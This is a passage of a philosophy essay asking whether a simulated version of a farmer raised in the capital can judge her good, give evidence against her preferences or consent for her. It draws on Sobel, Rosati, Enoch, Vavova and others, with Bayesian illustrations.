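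Ana would also keep what she already knew if she grew up farther, as Yudkowsky imagined it, but a different childhood takes away some knowledge as it adds other knowledge. The woman from the capital knows what a seminar is like, but she doesn't know which field floods or what it is like to be needed by animals every day, and both bear on what Ana would lose. On information alone, she is in some ways a worse adviser than Ana. It is also doubtful that she could make up for this by imagining Ana's life, given McMahan's point about psychological similarity, that people who grow up apart may hardly recognize each other.

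A defender might answer that a childhood is a source of information, since some things about a life can only be learned by living it. This claim is reasonable, and several philosophers accept it, but it leads to a serious problem for ideal advisers in general.

### Can one adviser judge very different lives?

David Sobel raised the problem in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). His argument goes roughly as follows.

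1. To rank the lives Ana could lead, an adviser has to know what each of them is like for the person living it.
2. Descriptions are not enough for this, because some of what matters only becomes clear through experience.
3. So the adviser must in some sense go through the lives herself.
4. If she remembers the earlier lives during the later ones, she doesn't experience the later ones as Ana would. Village life feels different to someone who remembers twenty years as a surgeon.
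5. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it is unclear that she could take them in together, or which of the outlooks she has acquired she should use to compare them.

Sobel concludes that we have no good reason to believe in a single viewpoint whose ranking of these lives could constitute Ana's good.

When the essayist gwern summarized Sobel's argument on LessWrong, one commenter attacked the second step, suggesting that it contains the same fallacy as the thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Philosophers still disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red, so the comparison doesn't settle much. Another commenter thought that Sobel demands too precise a ranking. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and a good definition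 of baldness shouldn't supply one. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether farming or teaching would be the better life for Ana, even though either is clearly better than prison. This seems right to me, but it doesn't help Ana's system, because farm versus university is the kind of comparison that may have no determinate answer.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) by considering what sort of person an adviser would have to be. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, illustrates Rosati's argument with the choice between being attentive to other people's feelings and staying stubbornly blind to them. Unlike picking licorice ice cream over peach, which doesn't change a person's tastes, this choice also determines which sensibilities she develops and which she stifles. Normal people can fully appreciate either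 way of living only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own left with which to prefer either.

Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one leads to difficult problems. He points out that her arguments apply to theories on which the adviser knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything that the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting theory.

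These doubts do not strengthen the case for trusting the woman from the capital. Even if Sobel and Rosati are wrong and one adviser can appreciate both farming and university life, she is not that adviser, because she has lived only one of the two. Ana would come closer if she leased out her land and studied for a year, since she would remember the farm while attending lectures.

### What justifies idealizing?

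David Enoch asks a more basic question in *Why idealize?* (2005). We can usually easily explain why we prefer the opinion of someone well placed to judge. If Ana wants to know what her lease says, she should ask someone who has read it carefully, because a careful reader is more likely to be right. Enoch calls this kind of explanation the natural answer.

The natural answer assumes that there is something to get right, just as the terms of the lease don't depend on what the careful reader thinks. But on an ideal-adviser theory, the adviser's preference is supposed to make something good for Ana, so the adviser can't have her special position because she reliably judges what was good for Ana anyway. And if the theory started from the appealing thought that a person's good depends on what she wants, it is unclear why it should move away from her actual wants at all. Idealizing may look like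 a way to avoid embarrassing results, such as milk being good for Lonnie.

Some philosophers can use the natural answer because they don't think that preferences determine what is good. James Griffin, whose view Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, holds that desires are normatively subordinate to what is good, so it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable. On that view, a good adviser may be very useful, but only as a source of evidence about what is good.

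Someone who thinks that preferences come first can reply to Enoch with a case like Ahmed's. Ahmed wants to leave at six only because he wants to catch the train. Correcting his belief serves a wish he already has, so the reason for idealizing comes from Ahmed himself. The reply is good, but it justifies only corrections that have a basis in the actual person. It would justify telling Ana about the loan she has overlooked, because she wants her plans to work. Nothing comparable in Ana would justify replacing her parents. As the philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued, both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles in a theory can be, and a justification for one kind of idealizing may not carry over to another.

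Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealizing procedure, such as gaining full information or vividly imagining the facts. Different procedures could produce selves who disagree. Ana might come to value solitude if she read for ten years and then travelled, but company if she travelled first. A procedure therefore has to be chosen, and Carlsmith doubts that the hypothetical selves can choose it. He writes that they can't tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them".

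### The actual person's acceptance

Ana could choose to let them. Rosati makes this a requirement in her other argument against ideal advisers. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person can care about, and that an ideal adviser may fail to make the connection. Norlin gives the example of someone who makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. If the person herself has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wishes, and it is hard to see why those wishes should bind her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order a chocolate pie.

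Rosati requires, roughly, that the actual person be able to accept the adviser's standpoint as authoritative for her under "ordinary optimal conditions", in which she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Whether the connection exists therefore doesn't depend on a passing mood.

On a quiet evening, well rested and with the farm's accounts and a university prospectus on the table, Ana would probably care what a version of herself who understood the accounts better would want her to do. She may feel differently about the woman from the capital. If Ana says, "She's never had anything to do with this place, so why would I ask her?", that woman's standpoint fails Rosati's condition. If Ana has long wished to be more like such a woman, the standpoint may pass, but it would pass because of something Ana already cares about. A woman with the same upbringing would have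 no authority over a neighbour who lacked that wish.

Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations. People can have ideals that conflict with those motivations, so she thinks the theories can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, makes a related reply, arguing that personal ideals should count as part of a person's motivation. If Ana's ideal is to be an educated woman, an adviser should take it into account even though Ana never opens a book. This gives the adviser more to consider, but the ideal still has to be Ana's own.

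Ronald Dworkin defended an even closer connection between a person's good and her outlook. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall 2024), an article on the interests of people with dementia, explains his "endorsement thesis" that nothing can make someone's life better, except as a means, unless she endorses its value at some level. The thing must also be worth having. Franklin-Hall, who is sympathetic to the thesis, says that his own life might have been better if he had valued family more than achievement. But if he appreciates only achievement to any significant degree, achievement is what will benefit him. Similarly, a life among books might do little for Ana now, even if she would have had a better life as a lover of books.

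Franklin-Hall does accept that values a person no longer holds can affect her good. He describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and doesn't mind walking around his care home half-dressed, though he used to consider privacy essential to his dignity. Franklin-Hall argues that if Mr. Amato can no longer understand why privacy mattered to him, he hasn't revised that value, and it still counts as his last authentic verdict on the matter. The same argument doesn't support the woman from the capital, because her love of the city was never Ana's verdict, and Ana is able to consider and reject it.

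### Preferences that adapt to bad options

Rosati's condition has a weakness, because a bad upbringing can teach someone to expect so little that she rejects the standpoint from which she could see what it did to her. This is the best reason to think that the woman from the capital might know better.

Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster focused on changes that happen without the person's awareness, and distinguished them from deliberately shaping one's own character. Later writers applied the term to oppression. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water and didn't regard their situation as unjust or unhealthy until a government programme raised the subject.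 If such women say they are satisfied, a theory that measures their good by their preferences seems to excuse whoever left them without water.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives an example based on reports by Serene Khader. A woman grows up in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to starve herself in this way, and she fully identifies with the preference. Enoch thinks that identifying with it so fully makes her less autonomous than she would be if part of her rebelled against it.

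He also shows how easily people apply the label "adaptive" too widely. A teenager who loves music discovers that she will never be a great composer, and becomes a philosopher. If she always ranked philosophy second, ahead of law, her choice isn't adaptive, because her ranking hasn't changed. It becomes adaptive only if she convinces herself that she would prefer philosophy even if she could compose great music. Giving something up after learning that it requires more sacrifice than expected isn't adaptive either.

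Ana's case may look different after this correction. She left school at 15, so she would need years of catching up before she could even apply to university, while the woman from the capital could start in September. They could agree about how good an education is and still choose differently, because getting one would be much harder for Ana. To find out whether this explains her choice, someone could ask Ana what she would want if she already had a place, the money and the qualifications. If she says she would go tomorrow, her preference hasn't adapted. She is making the best of her options, and taking away the farm would leave her with worse ones.

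Suppose instead that Ana says she would stay, and that she came to feel this way after she had to leave school. Enoch thinks such a change is often irrational in some way. Being unable to study is no evidence that studying isn't worthwhile. Ana's preference changed because it was painful to want something out of reach. That pain is a reason to stop wanting it, but has no bearing on how good it is. Still, adapting may be sensible overall, and a preference with this history can be just as much the person's own as any other.

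Enoch traces deficits in autonomy to injustice, so that a preference is less than fully autonomous if wrongs against the person shaped it in the appropriate way. He admits that "in the appropriate way" is hard to spell out, and gives the example of a man whose kidnapper holds him for years in a room with a piano. If the man comes to love playing and still loves it after his release, the love is his own because the injustice was incidental to it, even though he wouldn't have it without the kidnapping.

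Suppose Ana's district paid for boys to board in town after the age of 15 but unjustly refused to pay for girls. If this left her on the farm and she grew to love the work, she resembles the prisoner with the piano. If she came to believe that study isn't for women like her, and wants the farm because of that, the injustice shaped the preference itself. Enoch treats this as a matter of degree that depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

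### Does the defect give authority to someone else?

Even if injustice spoiled Ana's preference and the woman from the capital escaped that injustice, a defender of the simulation couldn't conclude from this that the woman's preference should replace Ana's. If someone signs a contract at gunpoint, it doesn't bind her, but she isn't then bound by whatever contract she would have signed in a happier life. In the same way, the injustice could deprive Ana's preference of authority without giving authority to the other woman's.

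Enoch says in a footnote that the oppressive order leaves the self-starving woman with no possible life that is really hers any longer, rather than keeping her from one that is. If he is right, no alternative history contains a true self for a simulator to consult.

The defender has a better argument, but it supports a much smaller change than the one in Ana's simulation. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, we subtract two degrees. The defender says that if an injustice distorted Ana's preference, we should likewise imagine her history without the injustice and see what she prefers. This appealing argument explains why a differently raised self might seem to have a stronger claim than a stranger. But to remove the injustice, the operator only needs to simulate a district that also pays for girls to board. In that history, Ana has the same parents and spends her weekends and summers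 on the farm. The argument gives no reason to move her family to the capital or make her parents teachers, and the Ana who boards in town might want to come home and farm.

The comparison with a thermometer also fails because it depends on there being a true temperature, which the faulty reading misses by two degrees. If the defender assumes there is also a true fact about Ana's good, the corrected preference is only a better measurement of that fact. If there is no such fact, it isn't clear what the subtraction is supposed to recover. Seven years in town would remove an old distortion but also give Ana new attachments, and there may be no way to separate the two effects.

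Enoch considers whether an unjust history changes how much good it does someone to get what she wants. If preferences are like itches, their history makes no difference, since an itch is a reason to scratch however it came about. If preferences are instead responses to reasons, a bad history can discredit them, but then Enoch says it is unclear what advantage a preference-based theory has over one that directly specifies which things are good. His own claim is about a different part of well-being, the good of being the author of one's own life. Acting on a preference that injustice produced doesn't realize that good.

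A system that sold Ana's farm on the advice of a simulation wouldn't make her the author of her life either. Enoch allows people a remedy, which is to make such preferences their own. Ana might come to understand why she once thought study wasn't for her, look at the farm again with that in mind, and decide to keep it. He leaves open exactly what this requires, but only Ana can do it. Khader's approach, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), also depends on the actual person. She asks whether people would change a suspect preference after scrutinizing it and living in conditions better for human flourishing, and wants development workers to deliberate with them about it.

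Enoch also does not think that an autonomy deficit is itself a reason to interfere. It weakens one important reason for leaving the person alone, but others remain. He distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments, which injustice can undermine, from sovereignty, which is having the last word. The self-starving woman can still have the last word about what she eats, and denying her that would attack her sovereignty.

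### Ben and the farm

Ben grew up in the capital, where both his parents taught. He studied law and likes his job. A system simulates a Ben who grew up on a hill farm and left school at 15. This simulated Ben would rather farm, and he thinks the actual Ben should leave the law and buy land.

Hardly anyone would conclude from this that farming is good for Ben. But his case has the same structure as Ana's: a simulated self with a different upbringing disagrees with the actual person. The possible rules give the following results.

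| Whose preference settles the matter | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The self with the other upbringing | Sells the farm | Buys a farm |
| The self who grew up in the capital | Sells the farm | Stays in the law |
| The self who grew up on a farm | Keeps the farm | Buys a farm |
| The actual person | Keeps the farm | Stays in the law |

Someone who wants Ana to sell and Ben to stay put needs the second rule and has to explain why the capital is the better place to judge from.

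Asking each self which preferences it would rather have won't settle which upbringing gives the better view. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses people whose choices will change what they value, such as someone deciding whether to adopt a child. One proposal is that he should ask which preferences he would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Before adopting, the person prefers being someone who puts his friends first, but afterwards he prefers being someone who puts his child first. Likewise, the Ana who farms may be glad to be a farmer, while the Ana from the capital is glad that she isn't one.

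Pettigrew also considers the proposal that the underlying preference never changes. A man who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may want physical pleasure throughout, and only his body has changed. Perhaps both Anas want absorbing work among people they know. If so, they agree about what matters, and since the actual Ana gets such work from the farm, the other Ana's preferences give her no reason to leave it. Pettigrew himself favours giving weight to the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, which don't include the Ana from the capital, though he acknowledges that the weights are hard to set.

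The defender can't settle the question by pointing out that people from the capital have more schooling, because schooling is only one kind of knowledge relevant to the choice. The Ben from the hill farm knows things about farming that the actual Ben doesn't. Nor is it enough that the capital has more careers to choose from, since someone who grew up there may never have seriously considered farming, just as Ana never seriously considered the law.

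Injustice can break the symmetry more convincingly. If the district wronged Ana and nobody wronged Ben, we have a reason to distrust her preference that doesn't apply to his. But this reason has nothing to do with the capital. Suppose that Ben's parents wanted him to be a lawyer, told him that farmers are stupid, and secretly sold the land that his grandfather had left him. Then Ben's preference would be the suspect one. In both cases, the reason for distrust comes from a judgement about who suffered an injustice, and we can make that judgement without simulating anyone.

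The defender's remaining option is to say that an education makes for a better life, which may well be true. But Greaves and Lederman exclude from "full information and rationality" any condition that one can justify only by prior claims about what is better for the person. Otherwise, they argue, some other account of what is good determines much or all of what the theory counts as good for the person, and the theory no longer bases well-being on preferences. The defender who chooses the capital because educated lives are better is in this position. She already has a view about what is good for Ana. If correct, that view gives Ana a reason to study regardless of what the simulated Ana prefers, and a simulation chosen because of the view can't make it true if it is mistaken.

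## Is the other self's disagreement evidence?

A defender of the simulation can claim only that the other woman's wish to sell has evidential authority, and stop arguing that the capital is the better place to judge from. That wish would then be a reason for Ana to doubt her own view, which may depend too much on where she happened to grow up. But it is a reason only if it depends at least a little on what is good for Ana.

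Philosophers discuss this kind of doubt as the problem of irrelevant influences, though they mostly apply it to beliefs rather than preferences.

### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is, such as "some bachelors are tall". Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* that Cohen found this pattern disturbing. In some sense he accepted the distinction because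 he had gone to Oxford, and going to Oxford is no reason to think it sound.

Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

1. If Ana had grown up in the capital, she would have believed that selling the farm was better.
2. Where she grew up has no bearing on whether selling is better.
3. Someone who learns that an irrelevant influence shaped her belief has a reason to think the belief is mistaken.
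4. Therefore Ana should be less confident that keeping the farm is better.

The third premise is the main problem. Irrelevant influences shape nearly everything people believe, so if the premise holds without exception, hardly anyone should be confident of anything.

Ronald Dworkin denied that the other self's disagreement is evidence at all. On his view, if Ana has good evidence for her belief, she can count herself lucky that her upbringing inclined her towards what the evidence supports. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own errors. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though facts about hypnotists aren't evidence about Maine.

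Ana could also reply, as permissivists do, that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one conclusion rational, as when a jury divides over a difficult case and no juror is being unreasonable. If Ana's evidence permits both conclusions, the fact that she could have reached the other one doesn't show that she reasoned badly. Miriam Schoenfield defends this view in "Permission to Believe" (2012), but she makes an exception for Cohen, who may have reasoned in ways that violate his own standards. Ana could be in the same position if she insists on checking figures before any large decision but discovers that she never checked the ones for the farm.

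White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a belief whose cause is also a reason for it. He thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Cohen's years at Oxford, by contrast, helped cause his belief but weren't a reason for it. On White's view, as Vavova presents it, Cohen should worry because other intelligent people disagree with him, not because his belief has this kind of cause, so whatever force the third premise has comes from that disagreement.

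To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to believe they would reject the distinction if it had any. This version is closest to Ana's case, since the woman from the capital doesn't exist either. White grants that this evidence would still undermine Cohen's belief. One explanation is that able philosophers can make a strong case for false views, and their students tend to believe them. White thinks explanations of this kind ultimately appeal to disagreement.

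Vavova thinks the real problem is that people may not have formed their actual beliefs reliably, and that disagreement only tends to accompany this problem. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would have good reason to doubt the opinion. On this view, what the woman from the capital thinks matters only to the extent that it helps show that something went wrong in how Ana formed her own view.

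### When should an influence cause doubt?

Vavova asks us to imagine taking part in an experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data so convincing that you buy your grandmother a puppy, although she hates animals. The experimenters then tell you that they hid images in the video for half of the participants to make them read the data this way, and that all of those participants were convinced. The experimenters can't tell you which version you saw.

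It would be a poor response to say, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so I must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video." One of the experimenters could also wonder whether someone had secretly influenced her, but she has no evidence that anyone did, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that someone influenced you.

Vavova concludes from cases like this that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. White considers a more demanding principle, on which you should lose confidence unless you have independent reason to think you are reliable. He distrusts it because it leads to general scepticism, and concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without independent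 support. Vavova thinks her weaker principle avoids scepticism without that entitlement. It doesn't require Ana to change her mind merely because she could have had a different childhood or could be a brain in a vat.

According to Vavova, Cohen has to revise his belief if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. He took Oxford and Harvard to be equally good at training philosophers. Since the two schools produced opposite beliefs, one of those beliefs must be wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard's. Vavova adds that Cohen needn't worry if Quine, at Harvard, was extremely charismatic and Ayer, at Oxford, was a bore, because the Harvard students would then be more likely to have simply followed their teacher.

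Whether the disagreement should worry Ana depends on which belief it concerns. Cohen would have known the same arguments at either school, but only the actual Ana has run the farm. So if she and her simulated self from the capital disagree about next year's income, Ana can explain the disagreement without doubting her own judgment.

She has no such advantage on whether country life is better than city life. Children probably learn to think well of the place where they grow up, and Ana can't show that this happens more in the capital than in the country merely by pointing out that people in the capital prefer the city. People are also poor at noticing their own biases. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses this "bias blind spot" in *Knowing Our Limits* (2019) to warn against dismissing disagreement among equals on the grounds that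 the other side is more biased.

Even where Ana should lose confidence in her view, it doesn't follow that she should adopt the other one. Vavova points out that people can't generally correct for a bad influence without knowing how it affected them. If a farm childhood makes people overrate the country, a city childhood may make them overrate the city, and the woman from the capital has just as much reason to revise her view. Two people who took this seriously might both end up unsure.

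### Dissenters who don't exist

Ballantyne's *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) argues that thinking about the colleagues they might have had can lead philosophers to abandon some of their views. These missing colleagues include talented people who went into other professions and philosophers who died young. Pigliucci's *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (2012) describes a talk in which Ballantyne presented the argument. Suppose some of these missing philosophers, who argue in roughly the way you do, had examined your best case for a belief and told you what they thought. Ballantyne says you would very likely now have a defeater, which is a reason to give the belief up. He concludes that you should take seriously the possibility that the belief isn't rational.

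In his handout for the talk, Ballantyne answered several objections. One is that the missing philosophers might agree with you, since they use the same methods, but he doubts that shared methods guarantee agreement. Another is that you might have a knockdown argument, but then you also need reasons to think it is one. A third is that the missing philosophers would cancel out, with some attacking your belief and others defending it. In reply, Ballantyne asked his audience to consider two sources that conflict about what you would have learned, presumably to show that such a conflict leaves you in doubt.

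Pigliucci found Ballantyne's argument ingenious but asked what anyone is supposed to do about it. We can't examine the arguments of counterfactual philosophers, because they don't exist, so we have to rely on objections from real people. A reader of his blog asked why we should imagine someone finding a counterargument instead of just asking whether one exists. Pigliucci conceded that this might just be a colourful way of asking that question, and added that Ballantyne seemed to want an argument for more humility without outright scepticism.

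A language model can write out objections that a missing critic might have made, which seems to remove one of these difficulties. But once Ana has an objection, it hardly matters who would have raised it. Suppose the simulated Ana writes that a new road will cut the farm off from its best grazing. Ana can check the council's plans. If the road is on them, she has a serious reason to consider selling, the same reason a neighbour could have given her. If there is no road, she doesn't have that reason, even if her other self from the capital would have believed in one.

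Ballantyne's missing philosophers examine your actual arguments. The simulated Ana hasn't examined Ana's, because the operator asked her only what she would do with a farm. The operator could give her Ana's reasons and ask what is wrong with them. That would be more useful, but there would be little point in giving the critic Ana's name or a childhood in the capital.

### Can a preference be mistaken?

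Cohen's worry was about a belief, and Vavova's conclusion about him assumes that one of the two schools got something wrong. A preference is neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious what Ana could have got wrong by wanting to keep the farm. That depends on why she wants to keep it. Suppose she gives three reasons:

- The farm will pay off its debts within six years.
- Working outdoors with animals is a better life for anyone than working in an office.
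- She loves the place.

The forecast about the debts can be false. If Ana learns that farmers' children in her district tend to be too optimistic about such things, she has the kind of evidence Vavova describes. If her preference depends on the forecast, doubts about the forecast should weaken the preference too.

The claim about working outdoors can also be mistaken, as long as there is some truth about which lives are good for people in general. It is the reason closest to Cohen's belief, because intelligent people disagree about it, their upbringing predicts which side they take, and neither upbringing clearly produces better judges. Ana should probably hold it less firmly than she does. Someone who thinks there is no such truth will say that Ana and the woman in the capital merely have different tastes, so neither is mistaken.

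Ana's love of the farm is different, because the woman from the capital can lack that love without contradicting her. If Ana had moved to another village at twenty, she might have married and loved someone else, but that gives her no reason to suspect that her love for her actual husband is a mistake.

Attachments sometimes rest on beliefs. If Ana loves the barn because she thinks her grandfather built it, but he bought it from a neighbour, her attachment rests on a mistake. Her attachment could also be bad for her, perhaps because it keeps her in a place where she is lonely, or it could be an adaptive preference. But these are claims about Ana, and they need evidence about her. Another woman's lack of the attachment doesn't support any of them.

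Attachments are also a problem for the argument's second premise, that Ana's upbringing has no bearing on whether selling is better. Vavova notes that a fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. In her example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it does bear on whether beliefs about her birthplace are true. Likewise, Ana's childhood on the farm has nothing to do with whether its debts will be paid off on time, but a lot to do with how much she would miss the place. If the question is which choice is better for Ana as she now is, her upbringing is partly relevant, and to that extent the argument doesn't apply.

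### How far should Ana's confidence fall?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Suppose Ana is 80% confident that keeping the farm is better for her. This is a belief about her own good, so it can be mistaken even though it partly concerns her attachments. She then learns from the model that the woman from the capital would want to sell. Assume for now that the model is right. Ana has to estimate how likely that woman would be to want to sell if keeping the farm were better for Ana, and how likely if it were not.

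Almost anyone raised in the city would sell a farm. Suppose the probability that Ana's city-raised self would want to sell is 0.90 if keeping the farm is better for Ana, and 0.95 if it isn't. The second figure is slightly higher because a city woman who might be tempted by a good farm would still sell a bad one. Among 100 women in Ana's position, keeping is better for 80, and 72 of those would have a city-raised self who wants to sell. Keeping is not better for the other 20, and 19 of those would have a city-raised self who wants to sell. Keeping is therefore better in 72 of the 91 cases where the city-raised self wants to sell, so Ana's confidence that keeping is better should fall from 80% to about 79%.

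Suppose instead that upbringing doesn't bias the answer, because everything depends on whether the farm's well will last another ten years. The woman from the capital would study a geologist's survey and want to sell only if she concluded that the well would run dry. If she would be right 80% of the time, she has a 0.2 probability of wanting to sell if keeping is better and 0.8 if it isn't. Of the 100 women, 16 of the 80 for whom keeping is better and 16 of the other 20 would then have a city-raised self who wants to sell. Keeping is better in half of these 32 cases, so Ana's confidence should fall to 50%.

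| How the other self would answer | Chance of "sell" if keeping is better | Chance of "sell" if it isn't | Ana's confidence after "sell" | Ana's confidence after "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly as her upbringing inclines her | 0.90 | 0.95 | 79% | 89% |
| Mostly as the facts incline her | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 94% |

The woman from the capital disagrees with Ana in both cases. Her disagreement is evidence only to the extent that the chance of hearing "sell" depends on which choice is actually better for Ana. She is far more likely to disagree in the first case, but Ana learns almost nothing from it, because she would hear "sell" there almost regardless of which choice is better. Ana would learn much more in that case from hearing that the woman wants to keep the farm, because she had little reason to expect it.

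Asking a hundred Anas from the capital would add almost nothing to asking one, because they would mostly say "sell" for the same reason. Agreement among Anas raised in a fishing port, a mining town and an army base could be better evidence, if those upbringings don't all bias them toward the same answer.

The figures are invented, but they show that the operator would need to know both how often city-raised people would sell a farm and how much more often they would sell when selling is better for someone like Ana than when it isn't. Nobody has records of how well counterfactual selves judge this. Real people who left farms for university, or who tried the city and came back, can at least report how things went.

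### Where did the 80% come from?

The calculation assumes Ana's 80% is correct. Cohen's worry suggests she should examine that figure first, because the reasoning used to discount the other woman's preference can apply equally to her own.

Suppose a woman with Ana's upbringing would have a 95% chance of wanting to keep the farm if keeping it were better for her, and a 90% chance if it weren't. If Ana starts out 50% confident that keeping it is better and treats her own wish as her only evidence, she should end up just over 51% confident. If she is 80% confident mainly because she feels strongly, she was overconfident before anyone ran a simulation. The simulation might help her notice this, but so might a conversation with a cousin who grew up in town.

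If Ana's 80% comes from other things, such as ten years of accounts and how well she sleeps after a day's work, the discovery matters much less. Her wish to keep the farm is also more than a sign of what is good for her, because only she would lose something she loves. She can therefore give her own wish some weight that she doesn't give the other woman's, without claiming to be the wiser of the two.

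Ana may still feel uneasy, and this can be reasonable even if she has no good reason to change her mind. Yarandi calls such situations "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. Learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief causes worry and gives a practical reason to address it, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Ana could ask an accountant from another district to go through the books, or spend a week in the capital with a friend who studies there. She would learn more from either than from the simulated preference, and she could do both while keeping the farm.

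## Can a counterfactual self consent for the actual person?

If a surgeon operates on Ana's knee without asking her, he wrongs her even if the operation goes well, but not if she agreed to it beforehand. The operation and its benefits are the same either way, so the difference must come from her consent. Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It has the same effect when a neighbour grazes his sheep on Ana's land or an estate agent puts her farm up for sale.

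Consent doesn't have to be wise to have this effect. If Ana sells the farm for half its value, the buyer still owns it. So a defender of the simulation could admit that the woman from the capital is a poor judge of what is good for Ana, and still argue that the system may sell because this woman's agreement has the same force as Ana's own signature.

Ana hasn't signed anything, so her consent would have to be hypothetical, meaning consent that a person didn't give but would have given under stated conditions. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with cases where such consent does seem to matter. Doctors may give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who will die without one, and a natural explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. In another case, adapted from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing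 it is unsafe. You don't share a language and there is no time to find an interpreter, so you hold him back. He objects, but he would have agreed if he had known the bridge was unsafe.

### No consent at all

The best-known objection comes from Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they chose without knowing their place in society. Dworkin replied in "The Original Position" (1975) that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one.

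Enoch isn't sure that this is fair to Rawls, but he explains how the same objection applies to consent. Ana has the power to let other people use her land. Like any power, it changes nothing until she exercises it, even if she would have exercised it in other circumstances.

Enoch also considers an objection that he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the unconscious patient, it goes like this:

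1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of her reasons for wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons for wanting to live.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to make it permissible.

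If this is right, the doctors could look directly at her reasons instead of asking what she would have agreed to. What she would have agreed to might still have evidential authority. Enoch compares this with asking what Jesus would do, which can guide Christians even if they don't think that Jesus's doing something is what makes it right.

### Needles, faith and salt

Enoch replies by imagining another unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids the transfusion but for whom surviving would be as good as for the original patient. Neither patient has agreed to or refused anything. Enoch is still sure that the two cases differ morally, even if the difference isn't enough to make the transfusion wrong. The natural way to describe the difference is that only the original patient would have agreed.

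He accepts the Transitivity Argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows, because something can depend on deeper facts and still be what matters. Suppose a poison acts quickly because it dissolves in water. Several molecular structures could make it dissolve, and with any of them it would act just as quickly, so its solubility explains its speed better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, because her family needs her, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in all these cases, but not if she wouldn't have agreed, then her hypothetical consent itself helps justify it.

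Enoch thinks this reply is plausible for "if she had been awake" but less so for "if she had been rational", because asking what a rational person would agree to may just be a way of asking what there is good reason to do. "If she had grown up in the capital" has the same weakness when the operator chooses the capital in the belief that educated people make better choices.

Enoch answers Dworkin's objection by asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. We want water, for example, because it quenches thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. To find out what consent is for, he compares the Christian Scientist with a patient who would refuse the transfusion only because needles terrify him. This patient may want to be rid of his fear and see it as something that happens to him. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants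 it to guide what she does. Enoch draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. Both patients may want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion, but only the Christian Scientist wants to have that desire and act on it.

Enoch thinks treating the Christian Scientist is therefore an assault on her self in a way that treating the anxious patient isn't. If the anxious patient faints, the main problem with giving him the transfusion is gone, but a main problem remains if the Christian Scientist faints. Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve this value, as long as the imagined conditions bring out the commitments a person identifies with and filter out the desires she doesn't.

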